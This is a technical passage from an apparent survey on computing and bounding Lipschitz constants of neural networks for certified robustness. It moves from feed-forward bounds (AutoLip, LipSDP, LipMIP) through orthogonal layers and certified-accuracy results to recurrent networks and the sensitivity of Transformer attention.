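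The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, measured in the 2-norm. A ReLU never moves two values further apart. A change to the input can therefore grow by at most one spectral norm per layer, and a network with weight matrices $M_1, \dots, M_K$ satisfies

$$L \le \|M_K\|_2 \cdots \|M_2\|_2\,\|M_1\|_2 .$$

Scaman and Virmaux extended this bound to any function that deep learning software can differentiate. Their algorithm, AutoLip, works as follows:

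1. Split the function into simple operations, in the order in which the software carries them out, and give the input the constant 1.
2. For each operation, find the largest possible norm of its derivative with respect to each of its arguments. Multiply each by the constant already found for that argument and add up the results.
3. The number found for the last operation is the bound.

For a plain chain of layers, this bound is the product above. Where the network sums branches, their constants add, so a block that outputs $x + g(x)$ has a bound of 1 plus the constant of $g$.

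The matrix $M$ of a convolution is usually too large to write down, but the power method can find its norm without constructing the matrix. The method starts with a random vector $v$, then repeatedly replaces $v$ with $M^\top M v$ and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that $M$ stretches most. Software can compute $M^\top M v$ as the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Mv\|_2^2$, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the layer. The method approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a slightly low value and makes the certificate unsound. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, as a remedy.

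On the triangle network, whose true constant is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$, the product is 3, because both layers have norm $\sqrt3$. The output layer adds up the three hidden values, and it lengthens a vector by $\sqrt3$ only if all three entries are equal. But the values entering the ReLUs always add up to zero, so they are never all positive, and no change of input can raise all three hidden values by the same amount. Moving from the origin to $(1, 1, 0)$, which is one of the steepest changes, shows where the loss occurs:

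| Stage | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| input | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 |
| after the first matrix | (2, −1, −1) | 2.45 |
| after the ReLUs | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| output | 2 | 2 |

The first matrix lengthens the vector by the full factor of 1.73. The ReLUs then shorten it, and the output layer leaves its length unchanged, although the product allows for another factor of 1.73.

### SeqLip

SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, accounts for how well neighbouring layers can align. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection).

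1. Decompose every weight matrix in this way.
2. Divide each stretch between the hidden layers on either side of the matrix by giving each its square root. The first and last matrices have only one such neighbour, which receives the whole stretch.
3. For each hidden layer, choose a slope between 0 and 1 for every unit so that the norm of the layer, combined with the rotations and stretches next to it, is as large as possible.
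4. Multiply the resulting norms.

With a single hidden layer, the division in step 2 does not loosen the bound, so trying all eight activation patterns of the triangle network gives exactly 1.414. Scaman and Virmaux search all patterns in step 3 for layers of up to 20 units. For wider layers they use gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Where they could compute the maximum, the error from gradient ascent was at most 1%.

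The bound can fall a lot if every matrix stretches one direction far more than all others and these directions are random. The ReLUs can align two of these directions by keeping the coordinates whose products are positive and removing the rest. In wide layers, the resulting alignment is about $1/\pi$, so each hidden layer lowers the bound by a factor of about 3.14. Four hidden layers would lower it almost a hundredfold.

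Trained networks gain less. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per hidden layer, small enough for a grid search to approximate the true constant well:

| Hidden layers | Grid search | SeqLip | AutoLip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 6 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 9 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

For a network with nine hidden layers, SeqLip's bound is about eight times smaller than AutoLip's but still more than a hundred times too large. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, AutoLip gives a bound of 36 million and the approximate version of SeqLip gives 5.5 million. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius of about a millionth.

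### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, treats all layers together. Take any two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $p_r$ be the resulting change in the value entering hidden unit $r$, and $s_r$ the change in the unit's output. The slope of a ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, so $s_r$ lies between 0 and $p_r$, which means

$$s_r^2 \le s_r\,p_r .$$

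The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Write down this inequality for every hidden unit.
2. Multiply each inequality by its own non-negative weight and add them all up.
3. Find the smallest number $\zeta$ for which some choice of weights makes the sum imply $(\Delta f)^2 \le \zeta\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2$. The Lipschitz constant is then at most $\sqrt{\zeta}$.

The implication in step 3 holds if a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Its entries depend linearly on $\zeta$ and the weights, so finding the smallest $\zeta$ is a semidefinite program.

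For the triangle network, the calculation fits on a few lines. By symmetry, the three weights can be equal. Write $S = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2$, and note that $\Delta f = s_1 + s_2 + s_3$. The sum of the inequalities is

$$S \;\le\; \sum_r s_r\,a_r^\top \Delta x \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_r s_r a_r\Big\|_2 \|\Delta x\|_2 .$$

The vectors $a_r$ have squared length 2 and pairwise inner products of −1, so the squared length of $\sum_r s_r a_r$ is $3S - (\Delta f)^2$. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

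$$(\Delta f)^2 \;\le\; 3S - \frac{S^2}{\|\Delta x\|_2^2} \;\le\; 2.25\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2,$$

where the right-hand bound is the value at $S = 1.5\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2$. LipSDP therefore gives 1.5, only 6% above the true constant. The remaining error comes from adding up the inequalities, because slack in one unit can make up for a violation in another.

Wang and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of the semidefinite program that reaches the best possible ratio of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so the two give the same number. Their own tool, GeoLIP, handles the infinity-norm:

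1. For one hidden layer, express the bound as a maximum over choices of 0 or 1 for each unit.
2. Convert these choices to 1 or −1.
3. Replace each sign with a vector of length 1, and each product of signs with an inner product. The best vectors are the solution of a semidefinite program.
4. For deeper networks, use the dual program and add inequalities like those of LipSDP for every layer.

In the infinity-norm, the triangle network has constant 2. GeoLIP gives 2.60, and the product of layer norms gives 6. Wang and colleagues tested GeoLIP on digit classifiers and compared it with LiPopt, an earlier method based on polynomial optimisation:

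| Network | Largest sampled gradient | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 16 units | 175 | 185 | 259 | 579 |
| 1 hidden layer, 256 units | 307 | 425 | 1,012 | 2,697 |
| 7 hidden layers, 64 units each | 1,131 | 8,327 | too slow | 82 million |

For the smallest network, a search through all activation patterns also gave 175, so 175 is the true constant and GeoLIP's bound is 6% too high. For the deepest network, GeoLIP's bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product and takes five and a half minutes per class to compute. The true constant could still be about seven times smaller than GeoLIP's bound.

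Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 that LipSDP-Network, the tightest of the several LipSDP variants, is unsound because it can return a number below the true Lipschitz constant. LipSDP-Neuron, the variant described above, uses one weight per hidden unit and is valid.

### Limits of semidefinite bounds and faster methods

The program in LipSDP contains a network's weights but not its biases, the constants that each layer adds. Kuang and colleagues prove that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a network with a single input has 100 hidden units of the form $\max(0, x - b_r)$, and adds 50 of them and subtracts the other 50. If all the $b_r$ are equal, the units cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the 50 added units switch on before the others, the slope reaches 50. LipSDP solves the same program in both cases, so its upper bound must be at least 50 even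 when the true constant is 0. In deep networks, these errors can multiply from layer to layer.

Units that never switch on cause the same problem. If $y = \max(0, 1000x)$ and $z = \max(0, -1000y)$, then $z$ is always zero. The product and LipSDP still give bounds of at least a million, because both allow the two units to have slope 1 at the same time.

Kuang and colleagues also found that a simpler method achieves much of the improvement that semidefinite programs do. Dividing all the weights and the bias that enter a ReLU by a positive number, and multiplying the weights that leave it by the same number, changes the product of the layer norms but not the network's output. For a digit classifier with 100 units per layer, choosing the best such factors lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a fast semidefinite method, gave a bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes, so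 rescaling achieved a little more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. Rescaling does not improve the bound for the triangle network, because its three units are interchangeable.

LipSDP quickly becomes harder to compute as networks grow because its matrix has a row for every input and hidden unit. Wang, Hu and colleagues say that standard algorithms for semidefinite programs do not scale to modern architectures because they need too much memory and time. ECLipsE replaces the single large constraint with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast is even faster, but its bounds are usually looser. Newer variants recover some of the lost tightness.

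Depth can also cause numerical trouble. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied the related semidefinite programs that test whether a given radius is safe. For deep networks, these programs can have no points that strictly satisfy the constraints, and standard solvers depend on such points.

### Bounds over a region

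A local constant requires only the gradients that occur in a given region. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published together with Fast-Lin, bounds them in three steps:

1. Use linear bounding to find the range of the value entering each unit over the region. A unit that is always on has slope 1, and one that is always off has slope 0. Any other unit may have either slope.
2. Multiply the weight matrices layer by layer, and keep a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the result. A unit with an uncertain slope widens these bounds.
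3. Take the largest possible absolute value of each coordinate of the gradient, and compute the dual norm of the resulting vector.

On a ball of radius 0.5 around $(1, 1, 0)$, no unit of the triangle network switches, so Fast-Lip gives exactly 1.414. On any ball around the origin, all three units can switch. Each coordinate of the gradient then lies between −1 and 1, so the bound is $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. The three coordinates cannot all reach their extremes at the same input, but Fast-Lip bounds each one separately. On large regions almost every unit is uncertain, and Kuang and colleagues consider such bounds uninformative there.

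The ranges from step 1 can also improve LipSDP. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses them to narrow the permitted slopes of each unit, which turns the global bound into a tighter local one. The ranges depend on the biases, so this version also uses some information that the global program lacks.

To verify a radius directly, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxations to tighten linear bounds over 2-norm balls. It is nearly as accurate as full semidefinite programs and handles networks with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters.

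### Exact search with LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact local constant for the 1-norm and the infinity-norm. Their algorithm, LipMIP, uses mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Bound the value entering each unit, and each quantity in the gradient calculation, over the region.
2. Give every ReLU a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and link it to the input with linear inequalities.
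3. Write out the chain rule from the last layer to the first. At each ReLU, it multiplies a number $t$ by $a$. If $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the product $y = ta$ is the only number that satisfies

$$l\,a \le y \le u\,a, \qquad t - u(1-a) \le y \le t - l(1-a).$$

4. Let a solver maximise the dual norm of the gradient under all these constraints.

A solver stopped early still returns a valid upper bound. Allowing every $a$ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary linear program, LipLP, which is much faster to solve and also yields an upper bound.

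With the exact value available, Jordan and Dimakis could measure the error of the other methods. They used digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 units, on infinity-norm balls of radius 0.1, and networks with 10 inputs and 70 hidden units, trained on synthetic data, on the whole unit cube:

| Method | Guarantee | Time for digits | Error for digits | Error for synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
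| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | none | 21 s | −37% | +28% |
| Product of norms | upper bound | under 1 ms | +213% | +997% |
| SeqLip | none | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 0 |

The local methods do best on the small balls, and LipSDP gives the tightest upper bound on the large cube. The comparison puts LipSDP at a disadvantage because LipSDP bounds the global constant in the 2-norm, while the exact values are local and for another norm. The standard deviation of LipMIP's running time was about as large as the average, even though these networks have at most 70 hidden units.

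Exact values are still useful for testing beliefs about training. On a synthetic dataset, penalising large weights produced a larger Lipschitz constant than using no penalty. Training on adversarial examples produced the lowest constant.

### Layers with constant 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1, and no estimation is necessary. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the scaled matrix shrinks most directions, which makes the margins small. Orthogonal matrices are better suited because they preserve the length of every vector. No direction is stretched more than another, so consecutive matrices cannot be misaligned, and the product of their norms equals the norm of their product.

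Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. One remedy, from Parseval networks, is to add a penalty for the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix, but the result is only approximately orthogonal. Most methods instead compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always yields a suitable matrix. The Cayley transform, for example, takes any square matrix $\theta$, forms $A = \theta - \theta^\top$ and returns

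$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

If $A$ has the rows $(0, -½)$ and $(½, 0)$, then $W$ is the rotation with rows $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. $W$ stays orthogonal however training changes $\theta$. For convolutions, a Fourier transform splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency, and the same formula applies to each.

Instead of that formula, SOC uses the matrix exponential of $A$, and BRO, the layer used in BRONet, uses reflections. AOL only rescales the columns of the weight matrix, which guarantees a norm of at most 1. In experiments, its matrices nevertheless become almost orthogonal by the end of training.

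Computing such formulas at every training step takes a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead use an optimiser that moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. Each update applies a small rotation to the weight matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential series are usually enough. Once per pass through the training data, the program resets each weight matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

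LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (with the edges of the image wrapped around) preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Each block of LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel and reverses the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and replaces some of the values with their absolute values.

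### Losses that raise the margin

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot raise its margins by scaling up all its scores, so its margins measure robustness directly. Certifying a radius $\varepsilon$ in the 2-norm requires a margin of $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, by the certificate formula. Training has to aim for such margins explicitly, since otherwise the certificates are valid but their radii are tiny.

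The simplest suitable loss is $\max(0,\; \sqrt2\,\varepsilon - m)$, where $m$ is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. It is zero once the network classifies the example correctly with a certificate of radius $\varepsilon$. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead subtract $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ from the score of the true class and apply the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small only if the true class still has the highest score after the subtraction.

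GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the second-highest score among the original classes plus $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. The network certifies an input exactly when this class does not have the highest score. BRONet uses a loss that reduces the reward for margins already large, so that training concentrates on inputs not yet certified.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Hu and colleagues report these results in the 2-norm, in percent:

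| Dataset and network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
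| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet (2025) | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change one of these numbers by 36 levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level each.

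On the full ImageNet collection, LipNeXt with two billion parameters has an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. The best earlier certified accuracy at that radius was 40.7%, which BRONet reached with generated training images. Without them, it reached 37.6%. The improvement is larger at radius 1, where LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the older LiResNet.

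These percentages depend on the constant being 1 in the deployed program. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier of this type and found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, as Brau and colleagues point out.

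### Whether a small constant limits what a network can fit

Requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not restrict the decision boundary, because dividing all the scores of a network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same boundary. With two classes, the ideal difference between the scores is the distance to the boundary, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. This function has constant 1, and its certificate equals the maximal safe radius at every input.

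The objection is stronger when it concerns networks whose every layer has constant 1, since these might not be able to represent all such functions. ReLU networks indeed have trouble with the absolute value. The usual formula,

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x),$$

needs two layers with norm $\sqrt2$ each. Reducing both norms to 1 leaves only $|x|/2$. Anil and colleagues proved that no plain stack of ReLU layers with constrained norms can represent the absolute value while preserving the length of gradients.

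Other designs avoid this limit. GroupSort, an activation function proposed by Anil and colleagues, sorts small groups of values, which doesn't change the length of the vector they form. A GroupSort network can compute $|x|$ using only layers with norm 1. The first layer turns $x$ into $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired, although only with norm constraints based on the infinity-norm. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that ReLU networks with constant 1 can do the same if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both theorems cover networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for several outputs.

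Kuang and colleagues also replace the activation function. Each unit outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so a small change in the input produces an output change of the same size. Their training method keeps the plain product of norms within a chosen Lipschitz bound. The resulting networks had a lower classification loss than AOL and three other constructions at most of the bounds the researchers tested.

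The theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training finds them. In practice, training for a larger certified radius still lowers accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has an accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet when trained for radius 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for radius 1. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at radius 108/255, which is higher than LipNeXt's, but AOL's ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

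Larger networks reduce this loss of accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt's layers from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theoretical result, cited by Wang and colleagues, that a network must be much larger to combine high accuracy with a small Lipschitz constant. Adding layers helps less than widening them, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

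The amount of training data can limit certified accuracy more than the size of the network does. On CIFAR-10, the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters certifies fewer images at radius 108/255 than the one with 64 million (43.3% against 45.9%), which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data reversed the decline. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy, so the gain per added image shrinks as the set grows.

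### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives certificates without needing the base network's Lipschitz constant. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most common classes under this noise, and let $\Psi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any base network, $\Psi^{-1}$ of each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ in the 2-norm. The gap between two classes then has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap by this bound gives the certified radius $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network. It is also probabilistic,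 because $p_A$ and $p_B$ can only be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, and higher confidence requires more copies for every input.

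## Lipschitz constants of recurrent networks and Transformers

Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and updates each vector using the others in a step called self-attention. Certifying such a network through its Lipschitz constant can be difficult for two reasons. The constant may be finite but hard to compute, in which case a proved upper bound can take its place. It is also possible that no finite constant exists, and then certification has to begin by restricting the inputs or changing the network.

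### Which networks the hardness theorems cover

The NP-hardness theorems of Scaman and Virmaux and Froese and colleagues are about feed-forward ReLU networks. Two older designs for text contain such networks as special cases. A simple recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state,

$$h_t = \max(0,\; W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

and a matrix $V$ turns the last state into scores. If the text has a single token and the state starts at zero, the scores are $V\max(0, Ux_1)$, which is exactly the type of network in Scaman and Virmaux's decision problem. A convolutional network for text applies the same weights to every window of neighbouring tokens, and if the window is as wide as the text, this is an ordinary hidden layer. Computing the exact constant is therefore NP-hard for both designs when they use ReLUs.

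For Transformers, the hardness transfers only under certain conditions, and the argument is an inference, not a published theorem. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, write a Transformer layer as attention followed by a feed-forward block. The block maps each token vector $y$ to

$$y + W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 y + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Apart from the leading $y$, which is called the residual copy, this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. It can contain any hard network $N$ if three conditions hold:

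1. Attention is off. Setting its value matrix to zero achieves this, because attention then adds nothing to the token.
2. The layer does not normalise its vectors, so the block receives the token itself.
3. The output ignores the residual copy. To arrange this, reserve one coordinate $z$ for the result of $N$, and add two hidden units that contribute $-\max(0,z) + \max(0,-z) = -z$. They cancel the copy of $z$, so the coordinate contains only the output of $N$, and the classifier reads no other coordinate.

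A Transformer layer with four coordinates and five hidden units can implement the triangle network from the hardness proof, and the Lipschitz constant of its output is again $\sqrt2$. Two such layers can implement the clique network, which has two hidden layers and a constant that is zero or positive depending on the graph. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constants of all ReLU Transformers without normalisation within any finite ratio.

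Many Transformers use GELU units instead of ReLUs. A GELU multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Its slope varies smoothly and reaches 1.1289, so the published proofs, which require slopes of exactly 0 or 1, do not cover it. Computing the Lipschitz constant is probably still hard with two hidden layers. The function $\text{GELU}(ct)/c$ differs from a ReLU by at most $0.17/c$, and the highest output of the clique network differs by 1 between graphs with and without a clique. For large $c$, a final unit with its threshold halfway between these two highest outputs has almost no slope anywhere in one case and a substantial slope somewhere in the other. This argument fails with one hidden layer, because the Lipschitz constants in the two cases differ by only a few per cent, which is less than the GELU's steeper slope can add.

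There seems to be no published theorem on how hard it is to compute attention's Lipschitz constant over a bounded region. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) reviews theorems on different questions, namely which functions Transformers can compute and how long it takes to compute their outputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that even a single attention layer is difficult to analyse, whereas in a feed-forward network each layer's constant is easy to find and the difficulty lies in combining layers.

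### How a bound compounds over a sequence

A recurrent network has a finite constant for every fixed text length, but the bound on it can grow quickly with that length. Let $a$ and $b$ be the spectral norms of $W$ and $U$, and let $\delta_t$ be the change in token $t$. Since a ReLU never moves two values further apart, one step gives

$$\|h_t - h'_t\|_2 \;\le\; a\,\|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}\|_2 + b\,\|\delta_t\|_2 .$$

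Over $T$ tokens, the change in token $t$ therefore contributes at most $b\,a^{T-t}\|\delta_t\|_2$ to the change in the last state. If every token may change, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound for the whole text:

$$L \le b\,\sqrt{1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(T-1)}} .$$

With $b = 1$, the bounds are:

| $a$ | Only the first of 20 tokens changes | Only the first of 100 | All 20 change | All 100 change |
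|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.00003 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 12,500 | 14.5 | 30,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,200 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |

Because every step uses the same matrix, a norm slightly above 1 is enough for exponential growth.

Sometimes the true constant grows just as fast. In a network with a single tanh unit, $h_t = \tanh(1.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, the slope of the last state with respect to the first input is exactly $1.1^{99}$, or about 12,500, when all 100 inputs are zero. But the state always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't change by more than 2. The slope is therefore this steep only over a tiny distance, and a certificate that applies it everywhere is far too cautious.

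In other networks, the bound grows with the length of the input even though the first token's actual influence does not. If $W$ has the rows $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$, its norm is 2, so the bound for the first token doubles with every additional token. But $W^2 = 0$, so a token has no influence on the state two steps later.

An LSTM, a recurrent design with a separate store of values, multiplies those values by gates between 0 and 1 that also depend on the input. A product of two input-dependent quantities may have no finite Lipschitz constant if they are unbounded, but here both are bounded. Each step adds less than 1 to the absolute value of a stored value, so after $t$ steps it is below $t$, and the Lipschitz constant for a fixed length is finite. The hardness theorems do not cover LSTMs, which use tanh and sigmoid units. Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the input, but neither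 factor is bounded.

### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the token vectors. For each token $i$, attention computes a weight for every token $j$ and returns a weighted average:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_k)}, \qquad f_i = V\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The matrices $A$ and $V$ come from training. The exponentials and the division form the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A Transformer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

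Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite global constant in any $p$-norm, as long as its weight matrices are not zero. A variant of their one-dimensional proof needs only three tokens that are plain numbers, with $A = V = 1$:

1. Let the tokens be $0$, $s$ and $-s$. The first token's scores are all zero, so its weights are ⅓ each and its output is 0.
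2. Move the first token from 0 to $1/s$. Its scores for the other two tokens become 1 and −1, however large $s$ is.
3. The weights of these two tokens become about 0.67 and 0.09, so the output moves to about $0.58\,s$.

| $s$ | Change in the first token | Change in its output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.76 | 57.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 5,750 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 575 | 575,000 |

For every $s \ge 1$ the ratio is at least $0.4\,s^2$, so it exceeds any proposed constant once $s is large enough. This growth comes from the product of two tokens inside each attention score. When the other tokens are far apart, a tiny change in one token is enough to redistribute its attention between them. Softmax does not cause the growth, since *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that its own constant is only ½ in the 2-norm.

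Attention is continuous, so every input with a positive margin has a positive maximal safe radius even if the global Lipschitz constant is infinite. An infinite constant therefore does not mean that the classifier is fragile, but it cannot be used to certify a positive radius.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

The example relies on tokens that grow without bound. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region because it is continuously differentiable. Embeddings of real texts lie in a bounded region because the vocabulary is finite. A ball around an embedded text is also bounded, although most of its points correspond to no word. But knowing that the constant is finite is of little use if it may be enormous. Kim and colleagues add that the region containing each later attention layer's inputs depends on all the layers before it.

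Castin and colleagues give an explicit bound in the 2-norm. For $n$ tokens of length at most $R$,

$$L \;\le\; \sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4\,(4n+1) + n} .$$

It grows with the square root of the text length and, for large tokens, with the square of their size. Models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. For these, $n+1$ replaces $4n+1$. Another bound, which goes back to Geshkovski and colleagues, does not depend on the length at all:

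$$L \;\le\; \|V\|_2\,\big(1 + 3\|A\|_2R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|_2R^2} .$$

With both matrix norms equal to 1, the bounds compare as follows:

| $R$ | $n$ | Attention | Masked attention | Length-independent bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 38.8 | 24.6 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 400 | 77.5 | 49.0 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,470 | 1,740 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| 10 | 400 | 6,930 | 3,470 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

Growth with $\sqrt n$ is unavoidable. Suppose $V$ is the identity and every token attends almost entirely to the same token. Moving that token by $\delta$ moves all $n$ outputs by about $\delta$, which changes the full output by about $\delta\sqrt n$ in the 2-norm. Castin and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\tfrac12\sqrt{n-1}$ for this choice of $V$, valid up to a length that grows exponentially with $R^2$. In BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, that length is far beyond any text a computer could process. Growth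 with $R^2$, however, requires unusual arrangements, such as the token at zero in the example.

Castin and colleagues measured how the slope grows with text length, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so doubling the length raised it by about 19%, compared with 41% under $\sqrt n$ growth. On inputs constructed to be difficult, it grew as $\sqrt n$. In the trained GPT-2, growth could exceed $\sqrt n$, apparently because the size of its token vectors varied with the length of the text. These are slopes at individual inputs, so they cannot replace a bound over a region.

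Yudin and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by including the attention weights. Write $X$ for the matrix of all tokens and $P$ for the matrix of weights. At the input $X$, the slope of attention is at most

$$\|V\|_2\,\Big(\|P\|_2 + 2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i \mu_i\Big), \qquad \mu_i \le p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the slope of softmax for token $i$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are that token's two largest weights. If two tokens share all the attention equally, $\mu_i$ is ½. If one receives 98% and two others 1% each, it is at most 0.03, and if 100 tokens receive equal shares, it is 0.01. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is divided between a few candidates.

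For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the true slope is about 67. The formula of Yudin and colleagues gives a bound of 134 at this input, while that of Castin and colleagues gives 625 for the whole region with $R = 10$. Because the formula of Yudin and colleagues applies at a single input, a certificate needs its largest value over a ball, where the attention weights can change. Their bound can also grow in proportion to $n$, although it was the tighter of the two on the image Transformers they tested.

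### The part played by layer normalisation

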